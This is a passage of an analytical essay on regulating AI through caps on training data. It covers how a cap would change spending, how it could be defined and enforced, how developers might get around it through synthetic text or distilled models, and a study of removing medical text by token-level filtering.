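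Halving the permitted text cuts spending to about a quarter. If chips perform twice as many operations per dollar, spending halves, but the number of operations stays the same. A method that makes each token as useful as two roughly doubles both the best model size and spending. So under a data cap, this company would use more compute if it found better ways of learning from text, but not if chips became cheaper.

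Hao and Merrill's model does not let compute substitute for data. Its quality formula treats model size and text as perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero, although they derive an elasticity of about 0.76 from the Chinchilla formula. It also leaves out repeated training on the same text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the company in their model would train a 50-billion-parameter model on the permitted trillion tokens for about $170,000 and stop, even though, by the single-pass formula, ten times the compute would remove more than a quarter of the reducible loss. The U²/E rule is a useful guide to how spending would change with the cap if compute could not replace text at all, but real developers would probably spend more.

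### What the cap would have to count

These calculations treat U as a known number, but a regulator would have to define it. Tokens are a poor legal unit because developers choose how to split text into them. The five published sets of language runs that Bryant and Liu reanalysed used vocabularies of about 32,000 to 65,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, so a developer could fit more text under a token cap by making whole phrases into single tokens. Counting documents would be worse, because a developer can join many documents into one. Bytes of raw text are harder to manipulate, although the amount of meaning per byte varies between languages, and bytes are a poor measure of image or sound data.

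Counting exact copies once barely weakens the cap, because a developer can already train on the permitted text repeatedly. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. If two reports of the same event count as one, a developer can collect every version of each story and gain whatever benefit the variety provides. If they count separately, the developer will remove the redundant reports and use the allowance for new material.

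The cap must also specify whether it covers the text a developer holds or the text it trains on. If it covers only training text, the developer can search a much larger collection for the best trillion tokens, so the cap encourages developers to select better text. A limit on all the text a developer holds would prevent that, and the developer might then not filter its text at all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied training with scarce data and a lot of compute, and found that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". Low-quality text hurt at small compute budgets, but large models with enough training closed the gap. A cap on holdings would therefore make filtering less useful for getting around the limit, but it would encourage developers to spend more compute on poor text.

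For generated text, the question is what data the model that wrote it was trained on. Kim and colleagues trained a model on 200 million tokens, then had it generate text without prompts to train a successor. The generated text added no outside data, so the gain came from compute. Counting that text towards the cap would restrict a use of compute, which may be more than the regulator intends.

If text from a model trained outside the cap were exempt, a developer could use it to bring in an unlimited amount of what that model had learned. Qin and colleagues, for example, used a rewriter trained on 11 trillion tokens. Starting from a trained model can also bring in outside data through its parameters, as when Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 further on mathematics. A workable cap would have to count all the text used to train the model, its starting parameters, its teachers and any model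 that wrote or selected its training text. Many capable models are already public, so a developer could easily conceal that it had used one.

A system can also gather data by acting. Bryant and Liu treat simulator runs and reinforcement learning steps as data that takes resources to produce. In one of their experiments, a network learned to predict how fluid flows through porous material from between 10 and 9,000 examples, each of which a conventional program has to solve. Where a good simulator exists, a developer can use compute to produce data directly, so a cap that exempts simulator output would barely limit them. A laboratory or a robot provides information from the outside world, and a system that chooses its own experiments can learn far more per byte than one that reads a fixed text, a difference that a cap on bytes would not capture. A cap on training data also would not limit what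 a finished system reads while it is running.

Enforcement would be difficult even with good definitions. At about four bytes per token, 1 trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and is much harder for inspectors to find than a building full of chips. Compute records would help a little, because training compute divided by six times the parameter count gives roughly the number of tokens processed. If a 54-billion-parameter model took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it processed about 10 trillion tokens. But inspectors could not tell from the records whether that was ten passes over the permitted 1 trillion tokens or one pass over 10 trillion different tokens, so they would need to see the text itself.

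### Removing one subject

A cap on total text limits the amount of training data but lets the developer choose what to include. A developer who wanted a model skilled in a dangerous field could use the whole allowance for text on that field. A regulator worried about one field might prefer to remove text on that subject and keep the rest.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this by training models of several sizes on text from which a classifier had removed medical material, either whole documents or individual tokens. The researchers compared each filtered model's loss on medical text with that of models trained on the unfiltered text, and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss.

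For the largest models, removing documents had the same effect on medical loss as cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. One likely reason is that medical sentences also appear in documents about other things. Models trained with token filtering were ten times less likely to answer medical questions correctly, while document filtering had a much weaker effect.

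Both kinds of filtering became more effective as training compute grew, because medical loss fell more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. A developer who multiplied compute by 7,000 would therefore still not catch up with the unfiltered models. By comparison, the single-pass formula implies that a developer who loses half of all text can restore the average loss with 26 per cent more compute. Text on other subjects can teach a model much of the same general language, but it rarely contains the dose of a particular drug. Extra compute still lowered the medical loss somewhat, so filtering made the subject much harder, but not impossible, to learn.

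The experiment does not test what happens if a developer puts the missing text back. Kim and colleagues improved a finished model considerably by training it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. If other subjects are as easy to add, a ban on one subject would have to cover every later stage of training, and the regulator would have to keep a fairly small collection of text from the developer.
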